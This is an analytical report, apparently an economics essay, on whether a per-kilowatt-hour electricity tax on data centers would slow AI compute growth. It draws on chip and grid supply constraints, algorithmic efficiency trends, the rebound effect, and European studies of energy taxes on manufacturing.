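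Nvidia wouldn't necessarily cut its chip prices to offset the tax. While buyers are waiting for chips, it can refuse a discount and sell to another buyer, so the data center operator has to pay the tax out of what it earns from the chips. A tax in one state gives Nvidia even less reason to offer a discount, because it can sell the same chips to operators elsewhere.

Recent price changes have been far larger than the tax. The cost of renting an H100 rose by about 30 percent between November 2025 and spring 2026, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*, because customers who couldn't get newer chips rented older ones. For a chip that rents for around $2 an hour, that increase is more than thirty times Virginia's tax of 1.4 cents an hour. The three main makers of the memory that AI chips need had already sold most of their output for 2026.

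Supply is growing quickly, however. Epoch AI cites industry estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC raised its capacity for packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a month at the end of 2025. Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Over several years, a tax that reduced chipmakers' profits would give them slightly less reason to expand, so it would reduce the quantity of compute more than it would in the short run. A tax of 1 cent would reduce that quantity by at most the 1 or 2 percent in the table.

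### When power is scarce

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the think tank CSIS, calls electricity the most binding constraint on American computing, ahead of chips. But the shortage is largely of grid connections, which grid operators don't allocate to the highest bidder, so it may not make a tax on electricity more effective.

According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), joining the queue for a grid connection costs almost nothing, and grid operators take requests in order of arrival. In October 2025, data centers with a combined demand of 143.5 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the main Texas grid, whose record demand from all customers was 85.9 gigawatts. Many such requests are speculative or duplicate requests made elsewhere. Even so, if a tax drove away a tenth of the applicants, the rest would still want far more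 power than the grid could supply, and they would take the vacated places.

A company that wants power sooner can pay for off-grid power instead of waiting for a grid connection. xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines in Memphis because the site could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened in 2024. Grid power is cheaper on average and more reliable, according to Works in Progress, yet 62 percent of data centers are considering off-grid power for faster connection or better reliability.

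In June 2026 Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) forecast in *US Grid Constraints* that on-site generation would power well over half of new US data centers from 2028. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of this market. They say buyers want power quickly and by a date they can rely on, but a utility that has promised 500 megawatts for 2027 may later say it can't deliver until 2029. They also estimate that Anthropic earns tens of billions of dollars a year for each gigawatt of computing. Even at $10 billion a year, a 1-gigawatt site would earn more in one month than it would owe in ten years of Virginia's tax.

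On-site generation also weakens the argument that a tax won't slow growth when power is scarce. Once a company can buy its own turbines or fuel cells, the grid no longer limits how much it can build. An extra megawatt costs whatever on-site power costs, plus any tax on it. The ordinary response formula applies again, with a higher starting price for electricity. But companies also have to wait for generating equipment. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the lead time for large gas turbines at three to four years, and equipment that can be delivered sooner, such as fuel cells, is in heavy demand.

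Power producers would bear little of the tax, because a fall in data centers' demand would barely lower the price producers can charge. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, estimate that data centers had raised US wholesale power prices by 6.9 percent by 2025. If the effect is proportional to data centers' demand, a 1.8 percent cut in that demand would lower wholesale prices by only about 0.1 percent.

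### Running and planned data centers

The owner of an H100 would keep it running even under a 50-cent tax, because renting it out brings in far more than its power costs. Turning it off would make sense only if electricity cost about $1.59 per kilowatt-hour or more.

Bitcoin miners, who also run specialized chips around the clock, are much closer to the electricity price at which they would shut down. The miner in *Expected Revenue, Risk, and Grid Impact of Bitcoin Mining* (2025) pays 8.85 cents per kilowatt-hour and breaks even at 10.42. Virginia's rate would take 70 percent of that margin, and the 3.2-cent tax that IMF staff calculated for data centers would make the miner shut down.

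Operators of existing data centers respond to power prices, but largely by moving work between hours and sites. Pan, Alexakis and Konstantinou (2026), in *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap*, simulated 11 Texas sites run by six operators, who had to complete at least 95 percent of the computing that customers requested. By following hourly prices, the operators cut their power bills by 7 to 29 percent. When they had to finish all the work on time, they still saved 13 percent in summer and 18 percent in winter. Operators could not reduce an electricity tax by shifting work between hours at a single site, because the tax per kilowatt-hour is the same at every hour.

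A company that hasn't started building can still avoid every cost, so it compares its expected revenue with the whole cost of the site. Virginia's tax would stop projects whose expected profit, after paying lenders and shareholders, is less than 0.9 percent of the total cost. The reduction in computing depends on how many planned projects are that close to breaking even.

The industry is growing so fast that planned sites soon matter more than running ones. If compute grows 2.6-fold in a year, about 62 percent of the compute running at the end of that year will be new. If companies keep all their present chips running and buy 1.8 percent fewer new ones, total compute would be 1.1 percent lower after one year, and the reduction would approach 1.8 percent as new chips made up more of the total.

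### The gas price shock of 2026

The war between Iran and the US and Israel provided a partial test of these arguments. From the end of February 2026, the fighting mostly closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas passes. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by around 70 percent. US prices stayed stable because the country produces more gas than it uses and its export terminals were already at capacity. Data centers in Europe and Asia therefore faced a jump in energy costs that those in the US did not.

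In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that data centers already running in Europe and Asia were unlikely to shut down, because power would first have to become enormously more expensive. It considered planned data centers more vulnerable. The large cloud companies have thinner margins than Nvidia or TSMC, and some of the smaller, newer ones were reportedly in weak financial shape. Epoch AI thought a 10 to 20 percent rise in total costs could be enough to stop some projects.

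The shock was probably smaller than that. Gas produces only part of the electricity in these regions, so Epoch AI treats the rise in gas prices as a rough upper limit on the rise in power prices. If power became 70 percent more expensive, the cost of its 1-gigawatt site would rise by about 5 percent. In a country where power had cost 15 cents per kilowatt-hour before the war, the rise would be about 8 percent. A tax of 12 to 24 cents per kilowatt-hour would raise the cost of the US site by 10 to 20 percent.

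A temporary rise in electricity prices affects construction less than a permanent tax of the same size, because a company plans for all the years it will use the servers. If power goes from 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to 17 for one year and then returns to 10, the operator pays about as much extra over five years as it would with a tax of 1.4 cents.

Epoch AI expected several responses to soften the effect of higher electricity prices on the world's total compute. Nvidia could cut its prices if too many customers couldn't afford to power its chips, and rising chip rents could make projects that were close to breaking even profitable. Companies might eventually move data centers planned for Europe and Asia to the US, though a shortage of sites with grid connections would limit this. The supply of chips was fairly safe from higher electricity prices, because TSMC spent less than 3 percent of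 its 2024 revenue on power.

World totals from later in the year are consistent with this forecast. In November, AI compute capacity was 2.6 times what it had been a year earlier, and chipmakers still couldn't meet demand. But total capacity can grow this fast even if companies cancel projects in Europe and Asia or move them to the US, so these figures don't show how many projects the higher gas prices stopped.

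## Would a tax push companies toward more efficient training?

A small electricity tax would give companies little extra reason to make AI training more efficient. Virginia's rate makes each kilowatt-hour saved worth 13 percent more, but each chip-hour saved worth only about 1 percent more, and AI's fastest efficiency gains have come from using fewer chip-hours. Companies have also tended to spend their savings on larger models, so efficiency helps them keep improving their models under a tax while their power use keeps growing.

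### Rates of improvement

A company can get more AI from a kilowatt-hour by buying chips and cooling that allow more operations for the same power, finding training methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations, or making better use of the machines it already has.

Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that the efficiency of the leading AI chips had doubled about every two years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the efficiency of whole systems rose 34 percent a year between 2019 and 2025. Most of this gain came from the chips, because the overhead for cooling and power losses improved by less than 5 percent a year. There isn't much overhead left to remove. In Epoch AI's model of a 1-gigawatt site, eliminating all of it would cut electricity use by 12 percent, which would roughly offset Virginia's tax.

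Companies once had an easier way to save power, which was to move computing from their own server rooms to large, modern data centers. Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that AI developers already use such sites, so they can't save power this way.

Training methods improve faster than chips, but estimates of the rate vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2- to 6-fold a year. At those rates, a developer could match today's model next year with between a sixth and a half of the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses 10-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2- and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate than any of these.

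The estimates differ so much partly because developers rarely disclose how much compute they use, so researchers have to fit trends to a handful of models. Ho also thinks that much of the gain comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Some of that data is text written by stronger models, which makes it cheap to catch up with the frontier but doesn't push it forward. Even a 2-fold gain, though, is faster than the 1.4-fold gain in chips.

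The evidence on using existing machines more efficiently is patchier. *MLPerf Power* (2024) compared successive results on identical hardware and found that new software alone raised energy efficiency by more than half in 18 percent of cases. For inference, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that energy use per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. That figure combines software and hardware gains, so it doesn't measure what operators can save without buying new machines.

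### Energy prices and invention

In 1932 the economist John Hicks proposed that when an input becomes more expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. If it applies to AI, an electricity tax should lead to chips and methods that need less power.

The classic test used household appliances. In 1999 Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, collected data on 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters, largely from Sears catalogs going back to 1958. They estimated how the cost of making each model depended on its features. For central air conditioners, the equation was

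ln k = α + β₁ ln f + β₂ ln c

where k is the cost, f is the power the model draws and c is its cooling capacity. β₁ is negative, because a model that draws less power costs more to make. If higher energy prices lowered α, manufacturers could make every model more cheaply. If higher prices moved β₁ toward zero, efficiency would cost less extra. Manufacturers could also respond without inventing anything, by selling more of the efficient models they already knew how to make. Newell and colleagues compared each year's models with energy prices three years earlier, since redesigning a product takes time.

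Energy prices had no effect on the overall pace of innovation, but they shifted its direction for only some products. They also changed which models manufacturers offered, especially after the government required efficiency labels. But much of the improvement in efficiency would have happened anyway. Room air conditioners became 1.2 percent more efficient each year from 1958 to 1993, even though electricity was about 9 percent cheaper relative to other goods in 1993 than in 1958.

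Patents show a clearer response. Using US patents from 1970 to 1994, *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp 2002) found that higher energy prices led to more energy-saving inventions. Inventors also produced more when they had better existing knowledge to build on, which suggests that a price signal would work well in a field as active as AI. Popp (1998) simulated a 10 percent energy tax on 13 energy-intensive industries, close to the 13 percent that Virginia's tax adds to the price of power. In the simulation, companies first saved energy mainly by substituting other inputs for it. In the long run, new inventions saved much more because each one built on those before it.

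*Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) found a similar pattern in the US economy as a whole. In the short run, businesses could hardly replace energy with equipment or labor. But energy-saving technology began improving much faster with the oil shocks of the 1970s, and in the long run it allowed businesses to replace a substantial amount of energy. Data centers probably work the same way, because an operator can do little about the power an installed chip needs but can buy a more efficient one next time.

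However, the oil shocks were far larger than any tax now under discussion. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, and a comparable rise in the electricity price in Epoch AI's model would take a tax of 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. Large price changes can redirect research. In *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, Dugoua and Gerarden (2023) estimate that raising the price of natural gas by the social cost of carbon, the estimated harm from its emissions, would increase patenting of clean electricity technology by about a third. Technological progress wouldn't necessarily increase by the same proportion.

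### What a small tax would add

Cutting the 1-gigawatt site's electricity use by 10 percent with no loss of computing would save $59 million a year without a tax and $67 million with Virginia's. Producing the same models with 10 percent less computing would also reduce the need for chips and buildings, so it would save $850 million a year without the tax and $858 million with it. The tax raises the value of the first improvement by about 14 percent and the second by about 1 percent.

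Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found algorithms that reduced the training time of language models by 1 percent. That improvement alone would save roughly enough to pay Virginia's tax on the training.

Even a strong response from chip designers would matter little. On the generous assumption that the pace of improvement in chips' energy efficiency rises by 13 percent, as much as the price of power, efficiency would grow by 46 percent a year instead of 40. After three years, chips would deliver 14 percent more operations per kilowatt-hour than without the tax. Because electricity is such a small part of the cost of computing, this would lower that cost by about 1 percent, again roughly the amount the tax adds.

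Operators could also run their chips more slowly, which cuts power use by a larger percentage than speed. Suppose slowing an H100 by 5 percent cuts its power use by 15 percent. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the owner would give up 10 cents of computing each hour to save 1.6 cents of electricity, or 1.8 cents with Virginia's tax. The tax would have to be about 45 cents per kilowatt-hour for the owner to break even.

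Scarce power already gives operators a stronger incentive to use electricity efficiently than a tax would. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems, now ranks hardware for AI agents mainly by "Agents per Megawatt", the number of agents a system can serve at once for each megawatt it draws. If a grid connection limits a site to 1 gigawatt, chips that are 40 percent more efficient let the operator sell 40 percent more computing. At $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt, the low figure used earlier for Anthropic, that is worth $4 billion a year before the cost of the extra chips, compared with $78 million for Virginia's tax on the same site.

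### Replacing compute with research

If compute became more expensive, a developer could hire more researchers to find better methods. It is unclear whether this would work, because Whitfill and Wu have two very different estimates of how easily researchers can replace compute (the elasticity of substitution), 2.58 and effectively zero. Even at the higher estimate, a 0.9 percent rise in the price of compute would lead a developer to use only about 2.3 percent less compute per researcher.

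Both estimates come from just 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's figures instead show experiments using more compute than final training runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if the ratio has changed a lot over time, the estimate near zero could be badly wrong.

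Better methods may depend on more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models and reversed individual improvements to see how much compute each saved. Most saved less than half the compute, and together they produced less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

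Much of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. In Epoch AI's reading of their results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in one 30 times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the trend value for notable models in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, 88 percent of that gain came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The benefits of both changes grow with compute.

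They conclude that limits on compute, including energy constraints, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. If so, a tax would slow AI in two ways, by reducing compute and by reducing the benefit of better algorithms. But their largest experiments used about 10^18 operations, and they extrapolated to runs thousands of times larger. They also left out most improvements in data and later stages of training. Ho notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

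Better training methods can make a tax delay AI capabilities by less time than it delays compute. With an elasticity of 2, Virginia's tax reduces compute by 1.8 percent, or ten days of growth if compute doubles every year. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used. If better methods also triple what developers can do with each unit of compute every year, regardless of how much compute they have, effective compute grows sixfold a year and the tax delays it by only about four days.

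If methods improved only because developers trained larger models, each new capability would require more compute, and the delay would remain ten days. Applying this assumption only to the 88 percent that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale gives a delay of about nine days. Virginia's tax has a tiny effect in either case, but for a tax of 50 cents the corresponding range is five months to a year.

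### Chinese developers and restricted chips

Chinese developers have faced a much stronger incentive to economize. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, recounts how the US government restricted exports of the most powerful training chips in October 2022. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia had slowed the connections between these chips to comply with the US rules.

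DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train. Meta had used 30.8 million for Llama 3.1, a model with similar scores released five months earlier (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2025, *Why AI demand for energy will continue to increase*). DeepSeek saved compute partly by using only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, at each step. It also did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers. The comparison leaves out the experiments that preceded the final training run.

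The two models differ by 28 million chip-hours, which would cost $56 million at $2 per chip-hour. Virginia's tax on the electricity for those hours would be about $390,000, assuming the rate of power use estimated for Grok 4. A company that passed up the $56 million saving would be unlikely to change its mind to avoid the tax.

Efficiency gains have probably not fully made up for having less compute. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. He doubts that better methods can close a tenfold gap, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and pay more for talented researchers. They can also copy their rivals' discoveries, especially when those rivals publish their models. Similarly, if a tax in one country led its developers to better methods,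 untaxed developers elsewhere could use them too.

Ho thinks the most effective shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can cut the compute needed several-fold, but the resulting model can be weaker than the stronger one. When DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion parameters on outputs from its larger R1, the smaller model scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent. Distillation also requires someone else to have trained the stronger model, so it wouldn't help the leading developers make up for compute they lost to a worldwide tax.

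Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed close to the frontier. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivaled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Epoch AI finds that the best models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Efficiency alone doesn't explain these short gaps, since Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. But if developers with a fraction of the leaders' compute can stay within months of them, losing 1 or 2 percent of compute to a tax would not hold a company back much.

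### Where the savings go

When something becomes more efficient, people often use more of it, which cancels part of the expected energy saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If the rebound exceeds 100 percent of the expected saving, total energy use rises.

More efficient chips cause little rebound in electricity use through lower prices. A chip that does 40 percent more operations per kilowatt-hour uses 29 percent less electricity per operation. Electricity is only 7 percent of the cost of computing, so that cost falls by just 2 percent. If the price elasticity of demand is 2, companies buy about 4 percent more computing, and their electricity use still falls by 26 percent.

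Better training and inference methods lower almost every part of the cost of AI, so they can cause a much larger rebound. The table shows what happens if a new method halves the compute needed for an AI service and the developer passes the full saving on to customers.

| Price elasticity of demand | Amount of AI service bought | Total compute and power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 29% less |
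| 1.1 | 2.1 times as much | 7% more |
| 2 | 4 times as much | 100% more |

If the elasticity is above 1, the better method increases power use. The table leaves out the possibility that a developer will use the saving to train a more capable model and attract new customers.

Frontier training has so far looked more like the last row than the first. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train in 2020 and drew 4.8 megawatts. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 1,100 times as many operations but drew only 23 times as much power, or 110 megawatts. Without better chips, longer training runs and other changes, Grok 3 would have needed more than 5 gigawatts. The developers used these gains to train much larger models, and power use still rose.

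*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a broader set of models. It measures software efficiency by operations per parameter, which is a poor measure because a developer may train a small model for longer to make it cheaper to run. But the rise in total energy use doesn't depend on that measure.

Investors briefly expected DeepSeek's methods to reduce the demand for chips and power. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Within six months, Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had recommitted to large investments in data centers, and Nvidia's shares had recovered most of their losses. MacCarthy and Klaus explain that the industry was used to efficiency gains and had always put them toward better models.

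The same could happen with inference. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* estimates that recent improvements in models, software and hardware could together cut energy use by a factor of 8 to 20. But requests that need long reasoning take more than ten times as much energy as ordinary ones, and if they made up 10 percent of requests, overall energy use could more than double.

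Efficiency gains also weaken a tax over time. With chips becoming 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, a constant tax per kilowatt-hour costs half as much per operation after two years. To keep the tax on each operation the same, Virginia would have to raise its rate from 1.1 cents to about 6 cents in five years and 32 cents in ten.

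## What happened when factories' energy was taxed?

Factories that paid more for energy used less of it, and most studies found no clear loss of output or jobs. In Germany, a surcharge for renewable power made up about a third of the industrial price of electricity in 2013. Plants that became exempt that year used only 3 percent more power than similar plants that paid it, and their sales were not measurably higher. If data centers respond the same way, a tax would slightly reduce their power use and leave their computing almost unchanged. But these studies cover existing plants, while much of the computing for future AI models will run in data centers that companies have not built yet.

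### How to isolate the effect of a tax

To measure what an energy tax did, economists look for plants that faced different energy prices for reasons unrelated to their business prospects. A simple before-and-after comparison would mix the tax's effect with changes in demand, technology and fuel prices. Comparing plants that pay the tax with plants that don't would also be misleading, because governments usually give discounts to the heaviest energy users.

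Britain's Climate Change Levy, which began in April 2001, added about 15 percent to a typical business's energy bill. The charge on electricity was 0.43 pence per kilowatt-hour, or 10 percent of the price manufacturers paid. Plants in some energy-intensive industries could get an 80 percent discount by agreeing to a target for energy use or emissions. Martin, de Preux and Wagner (2014), in *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing*, compared plants that paid the full rate with plants that got the discount until 2004, the year before the European emissions trading system began to cover many of the discounted plants.

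Plants chose whether to sign these agreements, and those that expected to use less energy anyway had more reason to sign. Only plants covered by an older pollution law could sign, so a factory that made glass containers qualified and one that recycled them did not, although both use a lot of energy. To avoid bias from plants' choices, Martin and colleagues used eligibility to predict which rate a plant paid, and measured how its energy use, output and jobs varied with the predicted rate. The targets were lenient, which limited the risk that they distorted the comparison by making discounted plants save energy too. By 2002 the industries with agreements had reported almost twice the carbon savings due by 2010.

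Germany's electricity tax of 1999 charged manufacturers a lower rate on electricity they used above a threshold, at first 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Flues and Lutz (2015), in *The Effect of Electricity Taxation on the German Manufacturing Sector*, compared firms just above and just below it. A firm that uses 51,000 kilowatt-hours should closely resemble one that uses 49,000, so a jump in sales or jobs at the threshold would probably come from the tax. This method, called regression discontinuity, fails if firms use more power to qualify for the lower rate, but Flues and Lutz found no unusual cluster of firms just above the threshold.

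The German surcharge for renewable power was much larger. It rose from 0.2 euro cents per kilowatt-hour in 2000 to 6.88 in 2017. Gerster and Lamp (2024), in *Energy Tax Exemptions and Industrial Production*, studied two versions of the exemption from it. Under the older version, a plant could apply if it had used more than 10 million kilowatt-hours two years earlier and electricity cost its owner more than 15 percent of value added (sales minus the cost of purchased inputs). Plants just below 10 million had a reason to waste power so they could qualify. Gerster and Lamp therefore looked at plants on either side of the threshold in 2008 and 2009, when the financial crisis made it hard for plants to control their consumption precisely.

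In 2013 the government lowered the threshold to 1 million kilowatt-hours. Gerster and Lamp paired 351 newly exempt plants with 351 similar ones in the same industries that still paid, and compared how much each group had changed since 2011. The two groups had followed similar trends before then.

French plants faced different energy prices even without an exemption, because some relied on gas and others on electricity or oil. *The impact of energy prices on socioeconomic and environmental performance* (Marin and Vona, 2021) used data on these plants from 1997 to 2015 to calculate how national price changes would have affected each plant if its early mix of fuels had stayed the same. This leaves out price changes that a plant itself caused, for instance by losing a bulk discount when its orders fell. The method measures the response to energy prices, of which taxes are only one part.

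### Energy use

The British plants that paid the full levy cut their electricity use by 22.6 percent relative to the discounted plants, although their electricity cost only about 8 percent more. The true figure could be anywhere from 1 to around 40 percent. For manufacturing as a whole, Martin and colleagues calculate a price elasticity of about 1.5, or 0.84 if their records missed many of the discounted plants. They suggest businesses may respond more to a tax than to other price increases because they expect a tax to last, and because the government promoted this one heavily.

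German plants responded much less. The 2013 exemption cut the price of an extra kilowatt-hour by 31 percent, but the newly exempt plants used only 3 percent more electricity, and the larger ones among them used 6 percent more. Gerster and Lamp estimate a price elasticity between 0.09 and 0.20. The difference in use grew to 7.7 percent by 2017, partly because the surcharge had risen.

Under the older German scheme, exempt plants near the threshold used about a third more electricity. A plant had to stay above 10 million kilowatt-hours to keep its exemption, and cheaper power made that easier, so the increase probably wasn't an ordinary response to price. When Gerster and Lamp left out more of the firms that couldn't have qualified, the estimated increase fell from 3.2 million kilowatt-hours to 1.9 million, an increase that could be due to chance. The 2013 result is a better guide to a tax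 that charges everyone the same rate.

The French estimate falls between the British and German ones. An earlier version of the French study, Marin and Vona (2017), *The Impact of Energy Prices on Socioeconomic and Environmental Performance*, gives an elasticity of 0.5 for total energy use. Among plants with long enough records, the elasticity was 0.25 at first and 0.5 once the effects of earlier price changes had built up.

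Virginia's tax makes power 13 percent more expensive at Epoch AI's 1-gigawatt site. Based on the lowest German elasticity, the site would use 1 percent less electricity as a result, and based on the British one, 17 percent less. The fall of about 4 percent calculated earlier is toward the low end. But a data center can save power without computing less, so the effect on factories' output matters more for AI.

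### Output and jobs

In Britain, output and employment were each about 8 percent higher at plants that paid the full levy than at plants that got a discount, but both differences could be due to chance. The margins of error rule out the full levy having reduced either one by more than about 2 percent relative to the discounted rate. Martin and colleagues had no data on profits, so they couldn't tell how much of the levy the owners absorbed.

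The levy was also a small burden. In 2000, energy costs were 1.2 percent of revenue at the typical plant that later paid the full rate, and 2.1 percent at the typical plant that later got the discount. A 15 percent rise in energy prices would therefore have cost these plants only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of revenue. Virginia's tax adds 0.9 percent to the yearly cost of Epoch AI's site, a percentage about three to five times as large.

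Flues and Lutz found no systematic effect of the German electricity tax on sales, exports, value added, investment or jobs. A version for the OECD, *Competitiveness Impacts of the German Electricity Tax*, suggests that the government could gradually remove the lower rate. But the firms in this comparison stood to save very little. In 1999 a firm that used 60,000 kilowatt-hours paid the lower rate only on the last 10,000, which saved it €80 a year on a tax bill of about €520. Epoch AI's site uses 60,000 kilowatt-hours in less than five minutes. How small firms responded to such small savings is weak evidence of how a company would respond to a tax bill of $78 million.

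The renewable surcharge is a better test. Gerster and Lamp calculate that the 2013 exemption saved the average newly exempt plant about €200,000 a year, or 0.7 percent of its sales. That is close to the 0.9 percent that Virginia's tax adds to the cost of a data center. The exempt plants had 0.8 percent higher sales and 0.7 percent more jobs than plants that paid the surcharge, but neither difference was statistically significant.

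The estimate of 0.8 percent is too imprecise to show whether output changed. Suppose the plants passed on the whole saving by cutting prices 0.7 percent. If the elasticity of demand for their products was 2, they would sell 1.4 percent more goods and take in 0.7 percent more money. If the elasticity was zero, they would sell the same amount and take in 0.7 percent less. The estimate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, so it fits both cases. It rules out a very large response but is compatible with the 1.8 percent fall in compute that an elasticity of 2 implies for Virginia's tax.

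The French results do show losses. In Marin and Vona's working paper, a 10 percent rise in energy prices reduced employment by 0.8 percent, or by about 1.3 percent once earlier price changes had taken effect. They cite two previous studies that found losses of 1.0 to 1.5 percent. In the published version, they estimate that a rise in energy prices large enough to cut a plant's carbon emissions by 10 percent also cuts its employment by 0.9 percent. They also find a modest loss of productivity. A carbon price of €56 would reduce employment only at larger plants in energy-intensive industries that face foreign competition.

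Another French study, *The Many Channels of Firms Adjustment to Energy Shocks* (2024), uses the expiry dates of firms' long-term energy contracts. Two similar firms could pay very different prices because one had to sign a new contract just after prices rose. Firms facing higher prices reduced output and employment, but they also charged their customers more, and their profits fell only slightly. They cut their energy use less for each percent of a large price rise than for each percent of a small one.

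The French losses don't necessarily contradict the British and German results. British plants on the full levy paid about 12 percent more for energy than discounted ones. At the French rate, that would have cost them 0.9 percent of their jobs, far too little to detect with a margin of error of more than 10 percentage points. The German exemption would have raised employment by at most about 2.5 percent, which is also within the margin of error. Together, the studies better support a small loss of output or jobs than no loss.

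### Closures and plants never built

British plants that paid the full levy were 5.9 percentage points more likely to close in a given year. Martin and colleagues point out that a plant about to close has little reason to pay the fixed costs of an agreement, so some plants may have paid the full levy because they were already expecting to close. They corrected for this using the fact that smaller plants were less likely to have agreements. The difference then disappeared, but the margin of error was about 16 percentage points either way, so the corrected estimate gives almost no information about whether the levy closed plants.

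In France, higher energy prices made plants more likely to close. Marin and Vona warn that their main estimates may understate the damage because they come from plants that stayed open. But companies with several plants moved some jobs between them, so the loss at a single plant can overstate the loss to the company. A cloud company with data centers in many states can similarly move computing between them.

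None of these comparisons counts plants that companies decided not to build, such as a British factory cancelled because of the levy. Investment by existing plants gives some indication of the effect on new capacity, but the German results differ. Flues and Lutz found no effect on investment. Gerster and Lamp found none in 2013, but the exempt plants invested significantly more than the others from 2014 to 2016. They may have been preparing to expand, although their sales hadn't clearly risen by 2017. Fossil fuels' share of their energy use fell, so they may also have been replacing machines that burned fuel with electrical equipment.

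Comparing plants within a country also misses any effect they all share. The discounted British plants still paid a fifth of the levy, so the comparison measures only the effect of the other four fifths. Germany used the revenue from its 1999 tax to lower social security contributions for every firm, and Flues and Lutz couldn't measure how much this helped. If a tax made a whole country less attractive to manufacturers, taxed and exempt plants could decline together without changing the difference between them.

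Competition between taxed and exempt factories can create the opposite error. If a taxed factory loses an order to an exempt one, sales fall in one group and rise in the other, so the difference between them is twice the taxed factory's loss, even though the country's total sales haven't changed. Comparing data centers in Virginia with those in Ohio to predict the effect of a national tax would have the same problem.

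### Would data centers respond the same way?

Data centers spend a larger share of their revenue on energy than the typical British plant did, but a much smaller share of their value added than the exempt German plants did. In the table, the 1-gigawatt site's revenue is assumed to equal its costs, and all of those costs except electricity count as value added.

| Site | Energy counted | Share of revenue | Share of value added |
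|---|---|---|---|
| UK plants that later paid the full levy, 2000 | All | 1.2% | – |
| UK plants that later got the discount, 2000 | All | 2.1% | – |
| German plants without an exemption, 2013 | Electricity | – | 4% |
| German plants newly exempt in 2013 | Electricity | – | 25% |
| Epoch AI's 1-gigawatt data center | Electricity | 7% | 7.5% |

A data center should therefore lose more output than the British plants, and less than the newly exempt German ones, for the same percentage rise in energy prices. Under the 2013 rules, a German firm had to spend at least 14 percent of its value added on electricity to qualify for the exemption. Epoch AI's site would spend just under that share even at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

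Data centers are more sensitive to a tax than these studies suggest because they are growing rapidly. The newly exempt German plants used an average of 5.2 million kilowatt-hours in 2011 and 5.3 million in 2013, so nearly all their capacity already existed. But most of next year's AI compute will be new, and companies can still cancel it or build it elsewhere. However, while chips and grid connections are scarce, other buyers will take up much of what one company cancels.

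Servers also wear out or become outdated within about three to seven years, whereas a cement kiln can run for decades. The German response more than doubled in four years, and the French one doubled in about two. A data center operator replaces most of its servers in that time, so it could respond fully sooner than a factory could. Much of its response would be to buy more efficient chips, but each time it replaces servers, it could also install the new ones where power isn't taxed.

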